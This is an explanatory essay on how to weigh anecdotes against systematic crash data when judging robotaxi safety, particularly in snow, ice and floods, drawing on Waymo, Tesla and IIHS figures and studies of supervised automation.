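# Anecdotes and systematic evidence on self-driving cars in snow, ice and other hazards

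## What do people mean when they say a self-driving car is safe?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, and cameras and other sensors to follow the road and traffic. Some still need a person at the wheel. Others, called robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), its cars had completed more than 20 million trips without a driver by May 2026, in cities that get little or no snow. Waymo and its rivals are now moving into places with snowy winters. Whether the cars are safe there is harder to establish than someone who has enjoyed a ride in one may think.

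Most people form their view from reports like these. In August 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) described a ride that Chuang took around a Denver park at Waymo's invitation. The van stopped at stop signs, waited for pedestrians and parked where it was allowed to. Many regular riders could say much the same of every trip they have taken. On 18 November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from the manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that it blocked one of the few lanes that cars could still use. A bystander's video of it went viral.

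Both reports are believable, but neither shows how often the car crashes or in which conditions. Chuang's ride is good evidence that the van could handle a few Denver streets in August, and the video is good evidence that a Waymo can stop in a very bad place when the street floods. Calculating crash rates for different conditions would require the number of crashes and the amount of driving, both broken down by weather. Neither report involved a crash, and a crash count would leave out a stalled car that nobody hit, even if it held up traffic.

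Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half in a Waymo on the morning of the flood while it pulled over at least ten times. In a post that Barmann reproduced, he wrote that he had taken about 500 rides and this was "by far the worst ever". The day before, he could honestly have vouched for the cars from long experience. But his 500 rides were about one in 40,000 of the trips that Waymo's fleet had completed by May, and few of them can have been through floodwater.

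### Rates, benchmarks and edge cases

Anecdotal evidence consists of reports of single experiences, gathered without a plan and without counting the occasions when nobody had anything to report. Systematic evidence consists of observations collected by a stated rule, with a known amount of driving, a comparison, and every outcome counted.

Exposure is the amount of driving over which someone counts events. It is usually measured in miles, though for rare situations it can be measured in encounters, such as the number of times a car met a skidding truck. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cites Tesla's first safety report on its robotaxis, which gives 608,130 miles in Dallas with no safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October. If those cars had crashed twice, a hypothetical number,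 the rate would be 2 ÷ 608,130, or about 3.3 crashes per million miles. Calculating that rate requires both the crash count and the mileage, so videos of the two crashes would not be enough.

We can't tell whether 3.3 is good without a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. For a fair comparison, the humans have to be driving on similar roads, and both counts have to follow the same rule about what a crash is. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* describes a case where the rule matters. The week before the launch, a Waymo van was in a three-vehicle crash near a Denver hospital. Waymo says the van stopped for a pedestrian and another vehicle hit it from behind, but witnesses told the station that they saw nobody crossing. This crash counts if the rule includes every crash a vehicle is involved in, but if the rule includes only crashes the vehicle causes, somebody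 first has to determine why the van stopped.

An edge case is a situation, or a combination of ordinary situations, that a driving system rarely encounters. What counts as rare depends on where the system drives, so packed snow is an edge case for a fleet in Phoenix but not for one in Minneapolis. Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* applied the term to a rainstorm in Austin, where one car would not cross a small puddle under an overpass and at least two others drove into a flooded stretch of road and stopped in the water. A witness to the puddle incident concluded that only a human driver can deal with every situation that comes up, which may be true, but the one incident she saw is not enough to show it.

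The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system's makers designed it to drive. European Union law makes it part of a vehicle's official approval. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the legal definition includes environmental restrictions, and a vehicle that reaches the boundary of its domain must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a safe stop, that a system must reach when it can no longer drive. Whether a stop is safe depends a good deal on where the car stops. Julia Daniel, who filmed the Waymo on Oak Street, complained that it was sitting in the shallowest of the flooded lanes and creating a hazard.

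The domain also limits what a crash rate can cover. At 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of more storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). That was very likely the right decision, but it means the fleet recorded no passenger miles or crashes in those hours, so a low crash rate for the month would not show how safely the cars drive through such a storm. A domain can also shrink. Less than a week before the pause, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and the company then took them off freeways everywhere. Any earlier crash rate that includes freeway miles now describes a somewhat different service.

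### A person at the wheel

In supervised driving, software drives while a human must watch the road and intervene when needed. Tesla sells this to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In driverless operation, no human is responsible for taking over. Waymo calls the miles its cars drive this way "rider-only miles".

A trip without a crash is much weaker evidence that the software is safe if a human was supervising, because the human may have prevented a crash. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100, and an attentive owner catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. If every uncaught mistake ends in a crash, the car crashes once in 10,000 trips. At two trips a day, the owner could expect to go more than 13 years between crashes, and would reasonably come to trust the car. Without the owner, the same software would crash once in 100 trips, or about every seven weeks.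 In general, if *p* is the chance of a dangerous mistake on a trip and *c* is the share of mistakes that the human catches, the chance of a crash is *p*(1 − *c*) with supervision and *p* without it. Supervised trips without a crash are evidence that *p*(1 − *c*) is low, but they don't show how much of that is due to the software.

Counting the interventions would help, but the count is not *p* either. It includes times when nervous drivers took over unnecessarily and leaves out mistakes that inattentive drivers missed. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?* pointed to years of forum discussion among people who had concluded that Tesla's system is not much use in rough weather, including one who urged others not to rely on a robot in the snow. Owners who take that advice drive in snow themselves, so their spotless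 record with the software comes from days with better weather.

Test footage calls for the same caution. Hunt (2026) reported in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* that Waymo released film in March 2026 of its cars on winter streets in six locations. Its self-driving tests in Philadelphia that winter had a driver aboard. Fish (2026) reported in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that people were still sitting in the driver's seat in Denver too. The film is evidence that the cars got down those streets. To judge driverless operation, a viewer would also want to know how often the people at the wheel stepped in and which drives the company left out.

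Driverless cars have no one at the wheel, but people can still help them. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that a customer service agent twice had to reverse a Waymo manually when floodwater in Atlanta repeatedly trapped it in May. An agent can free a stopped car, but that help comes too late in the last second before a collision, when a supervising driver might still brake.

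### Four claims

"Self-driving cars are safe" can mean at least four things:

1. The car was safe on this trip.
2. The car is safer than human drivers on average, where the fleet drives.
3. The car is safe in a named condition, such as packed snow.
4. The car is safe in a named emergency, such as an oncoming car that swerves into its lane.

People often argue for one of these with evidence for another, usually without noticing.

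For a single trip, the passenger's word is nearly enough to show that it was safe. We don't need statistics to believe that Chuang arrived without a collision. But a passenger who is looking at a phone can miss a close call, so the car's log of what its sensors detected and when it braked would be better evidence.

Testing a claim about average safety requires a full count of crashes, the number of driverless miles over which they happened, and a human crash rate from comparable roads. There is systematic evidence on this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo's cars than for human-driven vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, CBS News reported. None of those cities has a snowy winter, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in snow.

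An average can also be excellent while the car is dangerous in some particular condition. Take an imaginary fleet that drives 99% of its miles on bare roads and 1% on snow, and human drivers who split their miles the same way:

| | Fleet, crashes per million miles | Humans, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare road (99% of miles) | 1 | 3 |
| Snow (1% of miles) | 20 | 6 |
| All miles | 1.19 | 3.03 |

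The fleet's owner could truthfully advertise 61% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though passengers would face more than three times the human crash rate on a snowy day. These numbers are made up, and a real fleet might also do better than humans in snow. But the bottom row is the same sort of figure as the 68%, and nobody can calculate the row above from it alone.

A claim that a self-driving car is safe on packed snow needs evidence from driving or tests on packed snow, and a benchmark from people driving on the same surface. Metzger, a reporter for Denver's *Westword*, noted that Waymo's first winter of testing in the city was Denver's hottest and driest in nearly a century, which gave the cars little practice in snow and ice. The number of miles driven in snow is therefore better evidence than the number of months spent in a cold city. Even "snow" may be too broad a category, since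 slush, ice and packed snow are different surfaces and a car could handle one but slide on another.

Safety in emergencies is even harder to measure. A car might drive an enormous distance without meeting an oncoming vehicle in its own lane, and those miles would provide almost no evidence of how it would respond to one. Exposure is better measured here in encounters than in miles, but such encounters are rare in ordinary traffic. The practical alternative is for engineers to run scenario tests, in which they stage one defined situation on a track or in simulation and repeat it with different parameters, such as the other car's speed, the distance at which it swerves, and the grip of the road. They also have to decide beforehand what counts as a good result. Some of these collisions would be unavoidable for any driver, so it is fairer to judge the car in those cases by how it compares with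 an alert human in the same situation, or by how hard the impact was.

### Who drives without a human in late 2026

Waymo has by far the widest service in the United States. It operates 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, according to *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, an early December Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 cities in September, when service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo has since added Las Vegas. Its other cities are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami and Orlando. Hyundai-backed Motional began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas without a human supervisor in December, and Amazon's Zoox also offers rides there.

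Tesla's driverless service is younger and operates only in the South. *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, listed seven cities where the cars ran without a safety monitor at the start of November: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla has since announced a launch in San Antonio, but UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* notes that the company did not say whether safety operators would be in the cars. People still drive the cars in Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service.

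Of all these cities, only Denver has snowy winters. It averages about 56 inches of snow a year (the long-run figure at its airport is 47), while Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver, gets under five, according to TNW. Waymo is preparing to operate in other snowy cities too. It began preparing a service in Minneapolis in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and in early October 2026 it started testing with nobody at the wheel in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Tesla is also testing its two-seat Cybercab on roads around Detroit, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026). When Waymo opened in Denver, it did not say whether its cars would carry passengers through snow, and in late November the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing them in snow.

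## What can personal experience of ordinary rides show?

Someone who has taken 1,000 rides in a self-driving car without a crash has more experience of these cars than almost anyone. To judge how strongly this experience suggests the car is safe, we can calculate how often a dangerous car would also complete 1,000 rides without a crash. If it usually would, the passenger has learned little about whether her car is safe.

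### How often a dangerous car has a clean record

Suppose a car crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, and the risk is the same on every mile. Cut a journey of *m* miles into *k* short, equal stretches. The chance of a crash on each stretch is about *rm*/*k*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *rm*/*k*)ᵏ. As the stretches get shorter and more numerous, this approaches a simple formula:

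chance of no crash in *m* miles = exp(−*rm*)

If each of the 1,000 rides is 5 miles long, the passenger travels 5,000 miles. Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates is 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. At that rate, *rm* is about 0.019, and exp(−0.019) is about 0.98. A car as risky as the benchmark would therefore complete all 1,000 rides without such a crash about 98% of the time, and a car ten times as risky would still do so about 83% of the time.

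| Injury crashes per million miles | Chance of none in 1,000 five-mile rides |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (Waymo's published rate) | 99.7% |
| 3.77 (human benchmark) | 98.1% |
| 37.7 (ten times the benchmark) | 82.8% |
| 377 (a hundred times the benchmark) | 15.2% |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here it is 98.1 ÷ 82.8, or about 1.2, in favour of the car that matches the benchmark over the one that is ten times worse. By Bayes' rule, the passenger's new odds should be her earlier odds multiplied by that ratio. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, about two years of commuting by robotaxi should raise her probability for the safer car from 50% to 54%.

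Telling a good car from a very good one is even harder. The human benchmark is more than five times Waymo's published rate, yet the same 1,000 rides give a likelihood ratio of only 1.016 between them. A passenger who started out 50% confident that the car had the lower rate would end at 50.4%. Many people would find a ratio of 20 persuasive, but to get that between the benchmark and a car ten times worse, she would need to ride about 88,000 miles without an injury crash, which takes 24 years at two rides a day.

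### The rule of three

When a record of *n* rides contains no crashes, statisticians put the upper 95% bound on the chance of a crash per ride at about 3/*n*. If *p* is the chance of a crash on each ride, the chance of *n* clean rides in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. If the true crash chance were higher than that, a clean record this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

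After 1,000 rides without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.3% per ride, or one crash in every 333 rides. If each ride is five miles, that is 600 crashes per million miles, about 160 times the human benchmark for injury crashes. To lower the bound to that benchmark, one passenger would need to ride about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, which would take roughly 218 years at ten miles a day.

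Surgeons face the same problem when they have tried a new operation a few dozen times without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) credited the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to look at the upper limit of the risk before concluding from zero complications that a technique is safe.

People can also take the bound too seriously. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warned that upper 95% bounds can backfire when people choose them out of caution and then use them in further predictions or decisions. A passenger who had no crashes in 1,000 rides and treated 0.3% as her expected chance of a crash on each ride would predict three crashes in her next 1,000.

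Winkler and colleagues preferred to start from a prior based on everything already known. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before seeing the new data. Even priors meant to express ignorance affect the result. After 1,000 clean rides, a flat prior (every crash chance from 0 to 1 equally likely) gives an expected crash chance of about 1 in 1,000 per ride, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1 in 2,000. For a Waymo in a city where the company has operated for years, its fleet record is a far better starting point than either. Adding one passenger's 5,000 clean miles to the fleet's 271 million would not noticeably change the estimate.

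Ordinary rides are much better evidence about things that happen on nearly every ride. If those 1,000 rides took the passenger past 5,000 stop signs and the car never ran one, she can put an upper bound of about one in 1,700 on its rate of running them. She can also judge well whether the car brakes harshly or drops people off in awkward places.

She may have much less evidence about snow than her total of 1,000 rides suggests, because the 0.3% bound applies only to the mix of roads and weather in which she travelled. If 30 of her rides were in snow, the bound for a snowy ride is about 10%, and if none were, she has no bound for snow.

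### Why more stories do not solve the problem

A bigger sample would in principle overcome the limits of a small one. If 1,000 people each took 1,000 five-mile rides, they would cover 5 million miles, and cars that matched the human benchmark would have about 19 injury crashes. The chance that such cars would have none is about one in 150 million, so a record of no injury crashes would be overwhelming evidence that the cars were safer than the benchmark. But someone would have to choose the 1,000 people before knowing how their rides would go, and then hear back from all of them.

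Stories on social media are not a representative sample of rides, because passengers choose whether to post. Suppose a fleet completes a million rides and something alarming happens on 100 of them. Half of the alarmed passengers post about their ride, as does one in every 1,000 of the others. That makes 50 alarming posts and about 1,000 pleasant ones, so nearly 5% of posts describe an alarming ride when only 0.01% of rides were alarming. The bias could easily run the other way in a forum of enthusiasts, where members may post about many pleasant trips and keep quiet about the bad ones.

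The odds that a posted ride was alarming equal the true odds of an alarming ride multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of alarming rides that people post about and *b* is the share of uneventful rides that they post about. A reader who doesn't know *a*/*b* can't calculate the true odds from the posts, however many they read.

Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, built a collection of such videos. They wrote a program that searched more than 300,000 videos with phrases such as "ADAS crash" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance system), then reviewed the results by hand and kept 2,119 clips. The clips show 1,040 crashes, 602 near misses and 477 errors that the driver corrected before anything worse happened. All involve supervised driving, so none is direct evidence about driverless cars. Nearly half show a crash because the researchers went looking for crashes.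 The researchers also note that the number of clips for each type of error does not indicate how often it happens on the road.

Of the incidents Zhai and colleagues charted, 2.5% took place on snow or ice and 87.1% on dry roads. Judging the risk on snow from these figures would require knowing how much the cars drove on it with the system switched on, and the researchers had no mileage data. If snow made up 1% of those miles, the incident rate on snow was about two and a half times the rate elsewhere, but if it made up 5%, the rate was about half. They also removed footage in which people or animals were hurt, so some of the worst crashes are missing, whatever the weather.

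They did find that the assisted car was more likely to be at fault in crashes on wet or icy roads than on dry ones. That comparison doesn't require mileage, since it only concerns who was to blame once a crash had happened, but it assumes that owners post about crashes equally often whether or not their car was at fault. If owners are more likely to post when their own car slid than when another car slid into them, the same pattern would appear even if the software were no worse on ice.

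People's memories are selective too. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played participants lists of 39 names, made up of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who judged which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. The famous names were easier to recall, and the participants seem to have taken ease of recall as a sign of frequency. The study didn't test judgments about cars, but a video of a robotaxi in floodwater would very likely make such failures seem more common. Someone's own pleasant rides could just as easily make the cars seem safer, because they come to mind more readily than a stranger's crash.

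Friends' reports avoid some of the bias in what people choose to post, because most people would hear about it if a friend's robotaxi crashed. Twenty friends in Phoenix who have each taken 1,000 crash-free rides have together covered about 100,000 miles. The chance of no injury crash over that distance is 69% if the cars match the human benchmark, but only 2% if they are ten times worse. The likelihood ratio is about 30, so the friends' experience is real evidence about driving in Phoenix.

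The twenty friends would have had much the same rides whether or not the car slides on packed snow, so the ratio stays close to 1 for the question of whether it can stop there. Many stories about robotaxis leave that question open, including the August press reports from Denver by Chuang and by Metzger (2026), in *Waymo starts driverless rides in Denver soon. We got a sneak peek*.

In winter, the trips people don't take become important, whether they stay home in a blizzard or the company suspends service. Someone may have ridden without incident on 1,000 of the last 1,050 days, but if bad weather accounts for most of the other 50, she has almost no experience of the conditions that would worry her most.

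The car's software also changes. If the company updates it after every 250 rides, only the last 250 of the passenger's 1,000 rides were with the current version, and the bound for that version alone is 3/250, or 1.2% per ride. Her older rides are still some evidence about the current version, because an update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but she can't tell by riding which parts changed.

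### When smooth driving makes the supervisor worse

A supervised car's clean record depends partly on the driver catching the software's mistakes, and there is some evidence that drivers who come to trust the software get worse at catching them.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed what 76 people did at the wheel of a Volvo on a Swedish test track while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers told every participant to keep watching the road and to intervene when needed, and explained that the system could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Sixty had classroom training on this.

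For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another vehicle without trouble. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 people hit the object.

In a study by Pipkorn and colleagues, all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, yet 21 crashed. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Afterwards, every participant rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 people with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis in which 95% of the people who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

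The link between trust and crashing may be weaker than those numbers suggest. People rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an object while waiting for the car to brake is likely to report having trusted it. Everyone also had the same smooth half hour, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of their trust came from that and how much they already had. The crashes are harder to dismiss, because people who knew about the limitation and were looking straight ahead still relied on the car to brake.

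This matters for an owner who judges the software by her own clean record. In the earlier example, the owner catches 99% of the software's dangerous mistakes and crashes once in 10,000 trips. If years of smooth driving lower her catch rate to 90%, she will crash once in 1,000 trips with the same software, and she could not have predicted this from her record so far.

### What a single failure can prove

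No number of smooth rides can prove that a car never drives into deep water or always stops for a school bus, but one genuine recording of it doing otherwise can disprove the claim. The recording counts only if the software was driving at the time, which can be hard to establish from a video of a supervised car. Zhai and colleagues judged this from captions, the driver's hand position and gaze, and the model of the car, and left out clips in which the system's status was unclear.

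One failure is very poor evidence of how often failures happen, even when we know the number of rides. If a passenger has one crash in 1,000 rides, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a crash per ride runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

A single crash can still be a good reason for a passenger to change her mind. A car ten times as risky as the human benchmark is about eight times as likely as a car at the benchmark to give her exactly one injury crash in 5,000 miles. If she had thought the two equally likely, she should now put only about 11% on the safer one. The crash lowers her confidence in the safer car by 39 percentage points, whereas 1,000 clean rides would have raised it by four. The calculation also works for a friend's rides if she would have heard about them anyway, but not for a stranger's story that reached her because of the crash.

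Videos can also draw attention to hazards that nobody was counting. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened the petition on 9 October, 16 days after receiving it, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The document listed no crashes, injuries or deaths. Opening a petition means that the agency will evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the request, not that it has found that the cars speed.

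A study of crash rates would have missed the problem, if it is one, because there were no crashes to count. Passengers could easily miss it too, since a car doing 30 mph in a 20 mph zone feels smooth. If the footage is genuine and the school zones were active, three clips are enough to establish that the cars have sped through them. To find out how often this happens, NHTSA would need to know how many times the cars drove through an active school zone and how fast they were going each time.

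Near misses are useful for the same reason, and Zhai and colleagues complain that official crash reports usually leave them out. In one of their crash clips, a small car travelling the wrong way comes head-on at an assisted car, which starts turning right 1.2 seconds before they collide. Engineers could use the positions and timing in the clip as a starting point for testing how a car responds to that emergency.

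The crash clips aren't a reliable guide to typical reaction times, though. In those clips, the assisted cars began to evade an average of 1.07 seconds before impact, while in most of the near misses they began one to three seconds ahead. A car that reacts early is more likely to escape, and its clip then counts as a near miss, so the average for crashes leaves out many of the earliest reactions.

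### Are viral failures as misleading as smooth rides?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of American state road-safety offices, thinks people overreact to viral videos. He told Smart Cities Dive that we should judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one video or isolated incident.

He is right about average crash rates. If the 20 million trips that Waymo had completed by May 2026 averaged five miles, they came to 100 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet would have about 67 injury crashes at Waymo's published rate, 377 at the human benchmark, and 3,770 at ten times the human benchmark. Even 67 crashes spread over a year would be more than one a week. A crash video was therefore almost bound to turn up whether the cars were much safer than people or much more dangerous, so the likelihood ratio from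 seeing one is about 1. By that measure, a viral crash is slightly weaker evidence than 1,000 smooth rides of one's own.

The number of videos depends not only on how well the cars drive but also on how many are on the road and how many bystanders think a robotaxi is worth filming. Without mileage figures, an increase in videos could mean that the cars have got worse or just that there are more of them.

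Adkins's argument is weaker when the question is about a particular hazard. If one human driver speeds past a school, we learn something about that driver. But a fleet of robotaxis runs the same or nearly the same software, so whatever caused one car to speed past a school will probably cause others to do it in similar circumstances until the company fixes it. We can therefore learn more about the whole fleet from one video of that failure than from a smooth ride on a different street. Smart Cities Dive itself mentions Waymos that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles, all of which can happen many times before the crash rate goes up.

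Following Adkins's advice also requires data that most companies don't publish. He was responding to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's favourable report on Waymo. That report cautioned that its findings may not apply to other robotaxi companies or to places where Waymo might operate in future. It also said that other companies release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. Until that changes, people who want to know how those companies' cars behave will have to rely on videos, and should treat them as a list of things to check.

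## Do hundreds of millions of logged miles cover snow and ice?

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the most favourable case, a fleet that never kills anyone. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The rule of three, applied to miles instead of rides, gives the distance the fleet would have to cover without a death for us to be 95% confident that its rate is lower:

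3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles, nearly all with test drivers aboard.

Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, which makes the required mileage much larger. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation and staged scenarios.

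By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, more than 200 times Google's total in 2016. It says its cars now cover millions of miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. That distance would settle the question about deaths only if there had been none, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

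### What Waymo's figures measure

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 271.3 million miles is plenty to compare injury rates. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than a benchmark for human drivers predicts over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of about 58).

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated vehicles, and counts them regardless of fault. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and traffic mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. It does not adjust the rate for serious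 injuries, which probably makes the 95% figure slightly conservative.

A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside who can get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This gives driverless cars an advantage unrelated to how well they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect from crashes reported by all the companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger aboard, the share rises to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

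This compares how harmful crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't follow that 42% of Waymo's advantage is not real. Airbags are a useful check because Waymo's deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same reduction as for injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to be the main explanation.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method to reach its figure of 68% fewer crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed minor incidents from the robotaxi count instead of adjusting for crashes that people fail to report. During the years they studied, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

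The three researchers first discarded duplicate reports, incidents off public roads, incidents under manual control and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes. They then read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors. They judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those, including 64 in driverless operation.

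The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall result. Results for individual cities are much less consistent.

| | Waymo's data to June 2026: injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / humans | IIHS, 2021–2024: police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo / humans |
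|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% fewer) | 1.10 / 4.63 (76% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% fewer) | 1.56 / 2.40 (35% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% fewer) | 1.16 / 4.01 (71% fewer) |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (84% fewer) | 3.60 / 3.48 (3% more) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 (87% fewer) | not studied |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 (82% fewer) | 1.28 / 4.06 (68% fewer) |

Waymo's poor result in Austin in the IIHS study means very little because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over that distance.

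In San Francisco, the two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things and partly because they used different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use, whereas the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the driving its cars do, but it depends more on modelling. Even against the lower benchmark, its cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes.

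Both methods support the main finding, though the exact percentage depends heavily on which human drivers are in the benchmark. The IIHS study isn't entirely independent of Waymo either, since the company supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quoted the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that current federal data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

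### A good average with no snow in it

All of Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from the five places in the table. The company says its cities "do not have appreciable snow fall", so neither its data nor the human benchmark includes such weather. (Waymo opened in Denver in September, after the data end.) The IIHS study has the same gap. Of its 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 62 happened on dry roads, two on wet roads and none on any other surface. We would expect this of cars that hardly ever encountered snow, however well they drive on it.

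An overall crash rate is a weighted sum of the rates in different conditions:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *r*₁ is the crash rate in the first condition, *w*₁ is the share of miles driven in it, and so on. The shares add up to 1. If the share for snow is close to zero, the snow rate has almost no effect on *R*.

As with the imaginary fleet earlier, Waymo's average could stay good even if its cars did badly in snow. Suppose Waymo keeps its present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on 99% of its miles. The other 1% are in snow, where it has 20 injury crashes per million miles, about 30 times its usual rate. The overall rate is then:

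0.99 × 0.67 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.86 injury crashes per million miles

That is still about 77% below the benchmark of 3.77. The average would reach the benchmark only if the cars had about 311 injury crashes per million miles in snow, more than 80 times the benchmark rate.

Sorting the same crashes by weather would reveal the problem. Over 271.3 million miles, this hypothetical fleet would drive 2.7 million miles in snow and have about 54 injury crashes there, compared with the roughly ten that the all-weather benchmark predicts. Outside researchers could sort the real fleet's crashes this way, because Waymo's downloadable crash list includes the day and place of each crash, and they could look up the weather. But they couldn't calculate a crash rate for snow from the published data, because the mileage that Waymo describes publishing is broken down only by place. The traffic data behind the human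 benchmark are annual averages, so they don't show how far people drove on snowy days either.

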